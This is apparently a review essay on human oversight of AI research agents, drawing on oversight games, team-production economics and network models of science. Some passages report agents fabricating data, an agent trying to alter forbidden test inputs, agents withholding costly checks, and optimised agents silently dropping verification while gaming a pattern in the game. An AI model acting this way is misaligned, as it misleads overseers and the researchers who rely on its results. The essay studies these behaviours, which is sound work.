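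The agent also needs an accurate estimate of how likely its action is to be good. In the original example, asking an overseer who errs 20% of the time gives 5.6. An agent that wrongly believes its action has a 95% chance of being good acts without asking and gets 4. One that wrongly believes the chance is 50% switches itself off whenever no overseer is available and gets 0, when acting would have given 4.

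### When the agent knows more than the overseer

The off-switch game is a small assistance game. In an assistance game, a person and an AI maximise the same payoff, but only the person knows what it is, and the AI learns about it from her actions. This model fits an agent that doesn't know its user's goals. It doesn't cover an agent that knows things about its own proposal that its supervisor doesn't, because it has read the whole codebase or run the whole analysis.

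*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) models both kinds of private knowledge. Only the person knows how much each outcome matters to her, and only the agent knows whether its proposal is sound. Their choices come from *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025). The agent can *play* (act on its own) or *ask*, while the person can *trust* or *oversee*. If the agent plays, the action goes ahead. If it asks and she trusts, the action also goes ahead, but the team takes a penalty for asking. She can stop the action only if the agent asks and she oversees. In Tong's version they choose at the same time, so she has to decide in advance whether she would oversee if asked.

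In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a top shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, which the operator on the floor cannot see. She thinks there is a 30% chance that it isn't. The retrieval is worth +430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is broken, because the stack will probably topple. Her expected value is

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49,

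so she would let the robot go ahead even if it asked. This time the shelf is broken, and the robot knows it. But asking costs 100, and the robot expects her to trust it anyway, so it doesn't ask and the harm follows.

Now suppose both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is broken. She then learns from a request that the retrieval is worth −840, and she stops it. The robot isn't sure that she would want to stop it, because in the example there is a 50% chance that the retrieval is worth making for her even from a broken shelf. If she would want to stop it, the warnings gain 0.3 × (840 − 100) = 222 on average compared with never asking. If she wouldn't, they lose 0.3 × 100 = 30. The average gain for the team is (222 − 30)/2 = 96.

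### What makes a warning credible

The two versions of the story differ only in what the operator infers from a request; the robot's sensors and her preferences are the same. If she takes the request as uninformative, her estimate stays at 30%, below the 34% (430/1,270) at which she would start to oversee. If the request can only mean a broken shelf, her earlier estimate no longer matters, and the warnings are worth having if there is more than a 12% chance (100/840) that she would want to stop the retrieval.

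An imperfect warning can still be useful. If the robot also asks in a share f of the cases where the shelf is sound, she should still stop it whenever f is below 84%. But each false alarm loses the team 100 and may lose it a good retrieval, so the team's gain falls to 96 − 220.5f, which reaches zero at f = 44%. A robot that asked every time would give her no information and would lose 100 on each retrieval.

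Both patterns sustain themselves. If she ignores requests, the robot is right not to make any, which leaves her no reason to prepare for one. Since the two want the same outcome, they can get out of this situation by agreeing beforehand on what a request means. An agreement might not be enough if the agent had goals of its own, because it could withhold a warning that would interfere with them.

Without an agreement, repetition can help in two ways. First, she learns from results. In the warehouse, any outcome she can see after a retrieval from a broken shelf raises her estimate above 34%, so she would oversee the next request. But she learns this only after one such retrieval, and probably an accident.

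The other is that the robot warns her even though she will trust it this time. If she knows it asks only when the shelf is broken, she will be certain of the danger from the next round on. Tong shows that warning her every time is better than never warning her if the chance that she would want to stop the retrieval is above 12% divided by γ, the weight the team gives to the next round relative to this one. With γ = 0.9, the threshold is about 13%.

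Tong's proof assumes that the person knows what the agent's requests mean. Outside the model, the person would have to learn this from warnings that they ignored and that came true. They can't learn it from warnings they act on, because they never see what the blocked action would have done.

### An illustration with a fragile analysis

In a research version of this case, an agent has analysed a dataset and knows that its main effect disappears under most reasonable ways of cleaning the data. The researcher sees only the finished analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sound result is worth 10 to her, publishing a fragile one is worth −20, and 20% of the agent's analyses are fragile. A review or a warning subtracts 1.

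| Arrangement | Expected value per analysis |
|---|---|
| She publishes everything | 4 |
| She reviews everything and errs 20% of the time | 4.6 |
| She reviews everything and never errs | 7 |
| The agent warns her of half of the fragile analyses, and she drops those | 5.9 |
| The agent warns her of every fragile analysis, and she drops them | 7.8 |

Credible warnings work better here than even perfect review, because they take up the team's effort only when something is wrong. They also help when the person could not have found the problem herself. But they depend on the agent recognising which of its results are fragile, and on the person taking warnings seriously.

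She would take much longer to learn from results here than in the warehouse. Suppose the problem lies in a cleaning step that the agent uses in a series of papers, and that later work contradicts 20% of papers with the fault and 10% of papers without it. Tong proves that the average number of results she needs lies between L/η and (L + M)/η, where L is the distance in log-odds from her present belief to the point where she would start to oversee, η is the average evidence per result, and M is the most evidence one result can provide. If she starts with a 20% suspicion, she needs an average of between 16 and 31 papers before it passes one third, the level at which she would stop the agent.

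### Interruption without information

All of these calculations assume that the person can respond when asked. Emami and colleagues ran a small experiment in which nobody responded. They gave an agent based on GPT-5-mini ten tasks from AstaBench, a set of benchmarks for scientific agents. Each task ran from an idea to a finished report. Whenever the agent asked a question, it received an automatic prompt to continue.

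| Condition | Questions in ten tasks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No means of asking | 0 | 0.39 |
| A tool for asking, with encouragement to use it | 1 | 0.36 |
| Instructions to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The experiment therefore measures the effect of interruptions that give the agent no information. It resembles an off-switch game in which the overseer approves everything, so asking can only make the outcome worse. The lower score is not evidence that a scientist's answers would have hurt performance. The size of the interruptions' effect is also uncertain, because the first two scores differ by 0.03 with a difference of only one question. Emami and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

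The single question in the second condition may be more informative. When important resources were missing, the agent tended to make assumptions, and Emami and colleagues also saw it fabricate data or results. A warning would have been valuable in those cases. When the agent had to ask before every action, it asked for an evaluation of its work in 71% of its questions and for a correction in only 4%.

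### The timing of questions

A question can also come too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, propose that the value of a clarification at time t is at most

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0)·(1 − C(t)),

where VOI stands for value of information and C(t) measures how far the agent has committed itself without the missing fact. They define C(t) as the share of the actions so far that depend on that fact. But nearly every action depends on the goal, so by that definition the value of learning the goal would vanish after the first step. The formula makes more sense if C(t) is the share of the whole run's work that the agent can no longer undo. A programmer's agent can rewrite a file, while a laboratory's agent cannot recover a used sample.

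Gulati and colleagues tested the idea by removing one piece of information from each of 84 task variants and supplying it partway through. They measured time relative to the number of actions an agent needed with the full instructions. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% | Known from the start |
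|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Goal, code repair | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Input, code repair | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

On the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early recovered nearly all of the loss, while learning it halfway through recovered a tenth. The paper's abstract claims that any clarification after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than never asking. The code-repair results contradict this, since agents did clearly better than with no clarification even when it came 90% of the way through. This may be partly because a fully informed agent needed only one action for some of the repairs, so "early" and "late" were the same moment. A third benchmark, of office work, showed no reliable effect from clarifying the goal. Each row of the table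 is based on only 18 to 28 pairs of task and model, so the advice to settle the goal early is better supported than any exact deadline.

When the agents could choose when to ask questions, few asked early. In 100 office-work sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude 50%. Claude succeeded more often than GPT-5.2 (11% against 3%) despite asking less, but this doesn't show that its questions were better, because the models differ in many other ways. Newer models may also behave differently.

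### Where people step in during research

Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, varied the points at which a person could intervene in their automated research system. The system took ten machine-learning topics from an idea to a paper under each of seven arrangements. They scored the papers from 1 to 10 and counted 5 or more as acceptable.

| When a person intervenes | Valid papers | Mean score | Acceptable papers |
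|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| At three points up to the experiment's design | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| At three points after the experiment | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| At all six of those points | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| At every phase boundary | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
| At every step | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

Early and late interventions helped much more together than either did alone. Early advice on the design made experiments feasible, for example by cutting one from 240 conditions to 60, and later advice limited the claims to what the results supported. On another topic, the unaided system wrote a paper comparing eight methods that had all produced identical results. Its automatic check passed the results because the numbers were genuine. With human input, the system had to check whether the methods produced different results.

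Liu and colleagues conclude that targeted intervention works better than requiring approval at every step because, they say, routine approvals add noise without information. That would fit the AstaBench result. But the difference in acceptable papers, seven out of ten versus five out of ten, could easily be luck, and the mean scores exclude runs that produced no valid paper. The number of interventions is also unclear, since the text gives 19 for the targeted arrangement and 29 for step-by-step approval, while the table gives 6 and 23.

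In everyday work, people step in often but seldom take over. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how 56 participants developed an AI model with the help of agents. For 588 tasks, they recorded a difficulty and how it was resolved. A person helped resolve the difficulty in 76% of these tasks, usually by adding context (35%) or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (35%). People took over the work in only 0.7%, and agents recovered on their own in 23%. These figures rely on participants' memory of the worst difficulty in each task, so they do not mean that 76% of all tasks needed help. The paper also cites an OpenAI report that more than half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention.

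Other agents have completed whole projects with almost no help. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) records five runs in which agents worked for 6.5 to 11.7 hours before producing a draft, without receiving research advice or asking for permission. In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, agents needed people only for logistics, such as credentials and a software fault, before their papers were complete. But human graders rejected both papers, so a low rate of intervention doesn't mean that an agent needed no help.

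The logs of two longer projects show what the few interventions were for. *Pando* (2026), a study of methods for interpreting AI models, lists 22 human inputs to a research agent over 25.5 hours. Many only restarted the agent or dealt with code. One stopped it from changing the test inputs, which the rules forbade. People also urged it to try a method it had already judged unpromising, and the method failed. None of the inputs pointed to any of the agent's nine breakthroughs, but one, a suggestion to try radical approaches, ended almost four hours of small adjustments. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), people likewise told an agent that its progress had stalled and that it should try structural changes, without saying which.

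In both projects, the person contributed by noticing that the agent was stuck, which takes far less knowledge than finding the next idea. Neither project ran a second agent without the nudge for comparison, so the agents might have recovered by themselves. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents gave up their most ambitious ideas early and did not recover, and nobody was there to tell them to keep trying.

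## How does adding an AI change a team's effort and coordination?

A person can notice that an agent is stuck only if she is paying attention, and her attention depends partly on what the rest of the team does. Economists study this as team production, where joint output depends on several members' inputs and nobody can split it into separate contributions. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) argue that such a team needs both coordination, which means arranging who does what and in which order, and cooperation, which means that each member has a reason to do their part.

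### One goal, different information

Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied coordination on its own in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). In their model, team members all want the same result but know different things, and sharing what they know takes time or money.

Suppose a chemist and an agent share an instrument that can run one sample a day. Each has a sample that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 2, and each knows only the value of their own. If both submit, the run fails. Without communication, they do best by letting the chemist use the instrument every day, for an average value of 6 a day. If each submitted only good samples, the average would be 5, because both would submit on a quarter of days and neither would on another quarter.

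Now the chemist tells the agent each morning whether her sample is good. If it is, she runs it; otherwise the agent runs its own, for an average of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Her message adds 2 a day, so she should send it if the loss from sending it is less than that. A reply from the agent would add nothing, since two fully informed partners could get at most 8.

In 1972, Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz examined cooperation in which individual effort is hard to measure. If two people lift a heavy crate together, for example, nobody can tell from the result how hard each of them worked. Kling's *Alchian and Demsetz on Specialization and Firms* quotes their view that paying people by their contribution is about ten times as expensive in this kind of work as when outputs are separate. Their solution was a monitor who watches the others and keeps whatever is left after paying them, and so has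 a reason to watch carefully. The head of a laboratory has a similar role, but mental effort is harder to observe than physical effort.

### Two researchers who share the result

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, analysed teams whose members cannot see each other's effort. Suppose two researchers put in efforts e₁ and e₂, their output is worth e₁ + e₂, effort e costs whoever makes it e²/2, and they share the output equally. The first researcher's payoff is

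(e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2.

An extra unit of effort adds 1 to output but only 0.5 to her share, so she stops at e₁ = 0.5, and so does her colleague. Output is then 1 and their efforts cost 0.25, leaving a surplus of 0.75. If each had put in 1, output would have been 2, the cost 1 and the surplus 1. The problem gets worse in larger teams. With n equal members, each puts in 1/n, and the team achieves a fraction (2n − 1)/n² of the possible surplus, which is 75% for two people and 36% for five.

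Unequal shares don't help. If one researcher gets everything, she puts in an effort of 1 and her colleague puts in none, for a surplus of 0.5. Holmstrom's theorem, as Rasmusen (1987) restates it, is that no contract dividing all of the output among the members can lead them to choose the efficient effort. For both researchers to have the right incentive, each would have to lose 1 whenever the output fell by 1. Their losses would then total 2, but under such a contract they can total only 1, the amount by which the output fell.

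Holmstrom's remedy is to bring in an outsider, so that the payments to the team need not add up to the output. She could pay each researcher 1 if the output reaches 2, and keep the whole output otherwise. Each researcher then does best to put in 1, provided the other does. But a researcher who expects the other to do nothing does best to do nothing too, since reaching 2 alone would cost 2 and earn 1.

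Co-authors' shares of the credit for a paper don't have to add up to 100%. If hiring committees gave both co-authors full credit, each would have the right incentive. An agent doesn't need any credit, so a researcher who works with one instead of a colleague keeps the whole return on her effort and puts in the efficient amount, 1. In this example, a second researcher adds 0.25 to the surplus, but would add 0.5 if he made the efficient effort. An agent is therefore the better partner if it adds more than 0.25 after its running costs, even if it adds less than 0.5.

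### AI that replaces effort and AI that needs it

That example simply adds the agent's output to the researcher's. In most work, what the AI does also changes how much her next hour is worth. Let h be her effort, at a cost of 1 per unit, and m the AI's input. If the AI is a perfect substitute for her, the result is worth

2√(h + m).

She works until one more unit of effort adds less than 1 to this, which happens at h + m = 1. She therefore puts in 1 − m, and the output stays at 2 until the AI can do everything she used to do. If the AI is a complement, so that neither input is any use without the other, the result is worth

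2√(hm),

and she puts in h = m.

| AI input m | Effort, substitute | Output, substitute | Effort, complement | Output, complement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.8 | 2 | 4 |

In the first case, the AI helps even though output stays flat, because she saves a unit of effort for every unit the AI supplies and can use it on something else. A laboratory that counted only this project's output would conclude that the AI did nothing.

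Now suppose that she gets only half the value, because a co-author who has finished his part gets the rest. With the substitute and no AI, she puts in 0.25 instead of 1, and the surplus falls by 0.25. An AI with m above 0.25 reduces this loss, and at m = 1 the loss is zero, because she would put in no effort even if she got the full value. With the complement, she puts in m/4 instead of m, and the surplus falls by m/4. Hidden effort therefore matters less as the AI improves if the AI substitutes for her effort, and more if it complements it.

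An AI is probably close to a perfect substitute for a researcher in screening abstracts, labelling images and writing routine analysis code, since an hour of its work can replace an hour of hers. Their work is closer to complementary when the task is choosing a question for an agent to pursue or working out what a strange result means. *Agentic Neurosymbolic Collaboration for Mathematical Discovery* (2026) describes a project of this kind in combinatorics, which took about fifteen sessions over five days. The researcher set the goals and decided when to change direction, while the agent wrote and ran programs and turned the results into conjectures and proofs. More runs by the agent would have added to the researcher's work by producing more results to interpret.

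### Replacing one person in a chain

When a manager can't see how hard each person works, colleagues can make up for it by watching each other. In *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025) study how this peer monitoring changes when an AI takes over one person's task. In their model, workers act in sequence, and each can see whether the previous task was done. The manager sees only whether the whole project succeeds and pays the workers only if it does.

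Take three people who prepare samples, measure them and analyse the data. Doing a task costs c. The project is certain to succeed if all three do their tasks, and each skipped task halves the chance. Someone who finds the previous task undone will skip their own too, because their effort is now worth less. If the first person skips, all three do, and the chance of success falls to 12.5%. A wage w is enough to prevent this if

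w − c ≥ 0.125w,

so the first person needs 1.14c. The last has nobody after them, so skipping only halves the chance, and it takes 2c to keep them working.

An AI in this model always does its task. Cheng and colleagues give it the same cost as a person, so the two differ only in their incentives.

| Whom the AI replaces | First wage | Middle wage | Last wage | Total cost, with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
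| Nobody | 1.14c | 1.33c | 2c | 4.48c |
| First | – | 1.33c | 2c | 4.33c |
| Middle | 2c | – | 2c | 5c |
| Last | 1.33c | 2c | – | 4.33c |
| First 45% of the time, last 55% | 1.33c | 1.63c | 2c | 4.27c |

Replacing the middle person with an AI costs more than having no AI. The AI measures whatever samples it gets, so the last person sees a finished task and carries on working even if the first person did nothing. The first person's skipping therefore only halves the chance of success, and their wage has to rise from 1.14c to 2c to keep them working. Cheng and colleagues prove that in a team of three it is never best to replace the middle worker.

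In every row of the table, wages adjust so that everyone works, so the AI changes what the manager pays but not how often the project succeeds. If the laboratory put an AI in the middle position without changing pay, the first person would skip the task. The last person would expect this and skip too, and the chance of success would fall from 100% to 25%. Replacing the first person with an AI is the only one of these changes that requires no raise for anyone else.

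The cheapest arrangement alternates the AI between the two ends, but it works only if people don't know whom the AI has replaced on a given project. Keeping that secret would be hard in a small laboratory, and many scientists would object to it. If people can see where the AI is, the manager's lowest possible cost is 4.33c.

An AI that did the analysis only if the measurements were made properly would save much more. If one person skipped their step, those after them would skip theirs too, as before, so the other two would need only their original wages and the total would be 3.48c. An agent that fills in missing inputs with assumptions, as Emami and colleagues saw theirs do, has the opposite effect because it hides the gap from everyone who could have noticed it. The model's most useful lesson for research may be that an agent should stop when the work it receives is incomplete.

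Nobody has tested the model on real teams, and scientists work for curiosity and reputation as well as pay. Cheng and colleagues also assume that all workers are equally skilled. They note that the middle worker might be worth replacing if that person were less skilled or more expensive than the others.

### Do AI agents shirk?

The savings in the table depend on the AI never skipping its task, and they are small enough that even a low skip rate would cancel them. Suppose a successful project is worth 10c and the AI replaces the last person. The AI saves about 0.14c per project, but each skipped task lowers the expected value by 5c, so the saving is gone if the AI skips more than 3% of its tasks.

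An AI doesn't get tired or bored, but it may pursue something other than what its user wanted. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare the reward a developer specifies to an incomplete contract, which cannot cover every situation. People can therefore be unsure what an agent is optimising, even when it optimises very well.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, built a game to test whether language models withhold effort as Holmstrom's theory predicts. Each of two agents must choose an option for its own case, and one of the options is unsafe. Only the other agent can find out which one, and to do so it must pay a fee k and give up a reward of 0.35 for a small task of its own. It can then post a warning.

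In the main test a script played the partner, so that a query always led to success and no query always led to failure. Team success was worth 1 in total, of which the agent received a share α. Its private gain from a query was therefore

α − 0.35 − k.

When the fee is 0.10, a query gains the team 0.55, but an agent with a 40% share loses 0.05 by making it. The table shows how often three models made the query when they stood to lose 0.05, break even, or gain 0.05.

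| Model | Loses 0.05 | No difference | Gains 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra withheld effort almost exactly where the theory predicts. Claude Fable 5 did not, and made the query in 98% of the cases where doing so lowered its own payoff. Opus did so in 46% of such cases. Some of the explanations Fable 5 and Opus wrote put the partner's safety ahead of the model's own payoff. All four models answered questions about the payoffs almost perfectly, so the differences don't come from bad arithmetic.

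This contradicts the assumption that AI never shirks, but the game assigned each model a private payoff, so a model that did not query was acting in line with its objective. A laboratory chooses its own agents' objectives and could have each one maximise the whole team's result. Holmstrom shows that this is impossible for people who have to divide the output among themselves.

Even an agent with the right objective can fail at a later step. When the models played the full game with each other at a fee of 0.10, the small model Gemma-2-2B made the query 78% of the time, but the information reached its partner only 9% of the time. Fable 5 made the query only 27% of the time, far less often than with the scripted partner. Its teams never succeeded, while GPT-5.6 Sol's teams always did.

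Rewarding the team's result can also teach agents to avoid the effort. Malenfant used GEPA, a method that rewrites a model's instructions to raise its score, on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, while queries fell from 51% to 0.3%. The new instructions relied on a pattern in the game: the option with the highest visible value was always unsafe. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern and to zero when he reversed it. Under its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89% of the time with the pattern removed and 100% with it reversed.

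Until the pattern changed, nobody could have told from the results that the agents had stopped checking. A second method rewarded a query only if it led to a better outcome than the same case without one. Agents produced this way always made the query and always succeeded in all three versions. For a laboratory, this suggests looking at whether an agent ran its checks as well as whether its answers were right. But the game involved no people and represented effort as a number of points, so it doesn't show how often research agents skip real work.

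### When more collaborators lower the score

A team whose members all work hard can still do worse than a single agent if they don't combine what they know. Kotalwar, Das and Rosé (2026) studied this in *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration*, using 1,482 sessions on the 38 archaeology tasks from DiscoveryBench. In each task, a solver has to find a hypothesis that a dataset supports. One task was to find the century in which house sizes and the number of daggers fell together for the second time.

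Kotalwar and colleagues had an AI agent work alone, with a simulated data analyst, with a simulated researcher, or with both. They then added two remedies. In the first, the team wrote a shared record before starting of who knew what, who was responsible for what, and what evidence the answer needed. In the second, a particular member had to approve certain actions. When the team had both remedies, it decided which actions needed approval and from whom.

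| Team | No added structure | Shared record only | Approvals only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | – | – | – |
| Agent and analyst | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Agent, analyst and researcher | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.76 |

Without structure, the team of three did worst, although its simulated people did more work and the team exchanged more messages than either pair. The psychologist Ivan Steiner called this kind of shortfall process loss. In the task about houses and daggers, both collaborators commented on the analysis, but the agent still used the wrong criterion. With both remedies, the team checked the criterion before answering.

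The remedies raised the score of the team of three from 0.63 to 0.76, which is the clearest result in the study. The agent alone scored 0.71. Each score has a standard error of 0.05 to 0.07, so the differences between the agent alone and the team, with or without the remedies, could be due to chance. The study therefore gives good reason to add structure to an existing team, but weak evidence of synergy. On a separate measure of how well the evidence supported the answer, the agent alone scored 0.28 and the structured team of three only 0.23.

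The findings are also limited because the people were simulated. All team members, including the "humans", were the same language model, DeepSeek V3.2, with different instructions. The analyst and the researcher therefore had no knowledge that the agent lacked, and they probably made similar mistakes, which would make the benefit of collaborators look too small. They also never got bored or left the work to someone else, so the study doesn't test the effects of hidden effort. Nor does it give any weight to their time. The structured team of three exchanged 18 messages per task instead of 6, and if two of the members are scientists, the extra time could easily outweigh the benefit.

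A team can save people's time by involving them at fewer points. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen point out that when AI does a chain of steps, as in the model by Demirer and colleagues, a person has to verify only the final output. Suppose a check takes 20 minutes and finds every error, the AI repeats failed work without taking any of the person's time, and each of three steps succeeds with probability p. Checking every step takes 3/p checks on average, and checking only the end takes 1/p³. At p = 0.9, checking every step takes 67 minutes and checking only the end takes 27. At p = 0.5, checking only the end takes longer, 160 minutes against 120, because the whole chain usually fails. The single check saves time when p is above about 0.58.

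### Effort and skill

Little direct evidence exists on how an AI teammate affects people's effort. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, *Super Mario Meets AI*, which found that adding an AI to a team can disrupt coordination and lower individual effort and team performance. The teams played a video game with an AI that was not a language model, so the result may not carry over to research.

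Recent studies give more evidence about learning. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without the chatbot. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and were not reliably faster.

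Experienced people may lose skills as well. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. The doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of the earlier colonoscopies and 22.4% of the later ones. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes may explain the drop, but it is large enough to take seriously.

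When an AI substitutes for a researcher's effort, what she learns by working can still make effort worthwhile. Suppose each unit of effort also teaches her something worth 0.2 to her later work. She should then work until another unit would add only 0.8 to the current project, which happens at h + m = 1/0.8² = 1.56. With an AI that supplies m = 1, she should still put in 0.56, whereas someone who counts only the current project would put in nothing. A laboratory with a deadline, or a student who will soon leave it, has good reason to ignore the later benefit.

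The loss of skill may be greatest in debugging (finding and fixing errors in code), the skill that oversight needs most. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the gap between the two groups was widest on debugging questions. In Huang and colleagues' model, researchers who check poorly should not delegate. If delegating also makes researchers worse at checking, a laboratory that gains from it this year may lose from it later, even if the AI stays the same.

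## What happens when a whole research community relies on the same AI?

A team can benefit from following its AI's advice and still leave its field worse off, because other teams are following the same advice. Philosophers of science studied the general problem long before language models existed. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) asked how a community should divide its scientists among rival methods, and compared the best division with the one that results when everyone picks the method that looks most promising.

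### Six teams and two approaches

Suppose six teams want to solve the same problem, and there are two independent approaches. The better approach succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − 0.5ⁿ) if n teams try it, and the weaker one with probability 0.4(1 − 0.5ⁿ). Each extra team on an approach adds half as much to its probability of success as the team before it.

| Teams on the better approach | Teams on the weaker approach | Chance that somebody solves the problem |
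|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 78.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 82.0% |
| 4 | 2 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 80.5% |

A single team has a 40% chance of success with the better approach and a 20% chance with the weaker one, so an AI that advises each team separately will send all six to the better approach. That is the worst split in the table. The sixth team adds only 1.25 percentage points to the field's chance of success there, but would add 4.5 points on the weaker approach. The AI's estimates of both approaches are correct, but its recommendations don't account for how many other teams have already received the same advice.

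Kitcher found that selfish scientists may do better than high-minded ones. If everyone using a successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, crowding makes the method less attractive. Suppose each approach in the example has its own prize. A team that stays with the other five has a 13% chance of winning, while one that leaves has a 20% chance. One team leaves, no other team wants to follow, and the field ends up with an 82% chance of success, close to the best it can do.

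That result is fragile, though. If there is only one prize, and a coin toss decides who gets it when both approaches succeed, the team that leaves has a 12% chance of winning and would rather stay. Kitcher rules this case out by assuming that the two methods cannot both succeed. The University of Pennsylvania's project page *Division of Cognitive Labor* describes a broader objection by Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg. They argue that slightly weakening two key assumptions changes the behavior of Kitcher's model and a similar one by Michael Strevens, so that neither shows that competition for credit divides the work well.

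Some methods also need a critical mass of researchers, so a lone team that switches to one achieves almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory head who can move several people to the method at once. Cheap agents might have the same effect, since one researcher could put fifty of them on an unpopular method without persuading any colleagues.

### When shared results settle a question too early

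Kitcher's scientists know the odds from the start. In a model that the philosopher Kevin Zollman adapted from economics in 2007, they have to learn them from each other. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, describe a version with two treatments. A works half the time and B slightly more often, but nobody knows that B is better. Each scientist

1. starts with random beliefs about both treatments,
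2. tries the one she thinks better on a number of cases,
3. sees her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to,
4. updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule, and switches if the other treatment now looks better.

This is a bandit problem with many players, and if they all come to prefer A, nobody tests B again.

More communication makes that outcome more likely. Suppose A is known to work 50% of the time, B really works 60% of the time, and four teams each try B on ten cases. A team drops B if fewer than half of the cases it knows about succeed. If each team sees only its own results, it has a 17% chance of dropping B, but the chance that all four drop it is less than one in a thousand. If they pool their 40 cases, each team's chance of dropping B falls to 7%, but they all make the same choice. Pooling therefore helps each team in the short run but makes a complete loss of B roughly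 a hundred times as likely. When teams work separately and at least one keeps B, the others can return to it after seeing that team's later results.

Research on stomach ulcers may have gone this way. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) describe how an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria as a cause. Work on the bacterial hypothesis almost stopped, and decisive evidence for it came only in the 1980s, from a small group that had kept working on it.

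An AI that reads every paper and gives every laboratory the same summary has much the same effect as linking all the laboratories to each other, even if their scientists never talk. This matters more on harder problems. With 100 cases per team instead of ten, the four teams' pooled results would mislead them less than one time in 10,000. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor argued in 2017 that the benefit of communicating less is not robust to changes in the model's parameters. *Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) ran 10,000 simulations for each of several networks. A wrong consensus appeared in only a few runs, all on harder problems and all in the network that linked everyone to everyone. The danger is greatest where evidence is scarce and the options are close, as in much frontier research but not most routine work.

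Social pressure can stop a scientist from testing the better method even when she correctly believes it is better. In Weatherall and O'Connor's model, a method's value to a scientist rises by k for each colleague who chose it and falls by k for each who did not. Suppose she thinks A works 50% of the time and B 60%, and all six of her colleagues use A. With k = 0.01, A is worth 0.50 + 0.06 = 0.56 to her and B only 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54. She uses A, so nobody sees how B would have performed. In their simulations, conformity generally makes an accurate consensus less likely. A reviewer who expects every paper to use the AI's standard method could create this pressure without meaning to.

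The adviser's position in the network matters too. *Network Structure and Collective Intelligence in the Diffusion of Innovation* (2020) simulated people coordinating on a shared solution. With ten options, the most centralised networks settled on the best one less than 80% of the time, while decentralised networks nearly always did. With two options the gap was small, 96% against 99%. An AI that everybody consults is about as central as an adviser can be, although the simulation fits a community choosing a common standard better than researchers choosing an experiment.

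### Holding two theories at once

In Zollman's model, a scientist's opinion is an estimate of how well each option works. Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin (2026), in *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?*, argue that this leaves out the important ability to keep several theories in mind. Their "pluralist" scientists have separate beliefs about what each theory predicts and how far the evidence supports it. A "monist" has one set of estimates and can only adjust it.

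They simulated a simplified dispute over combustion. The phlogiston theory predicts that a burning substance loses mass, and the oxygen theory that it gains mass. In one experiment, 24 pluralist scientists first saw evidence for phlogiston. After 80 rounds the evidence changed to favour oxygen, but only four scientists could still see all of it clearly. When scientists told each other which theory they favoured, the other 20 became almost certain of the oxygen theory. When they shared only what each theory predicted, or nothing at all, the 20 did not become that certain in the remaining 520 rounds.

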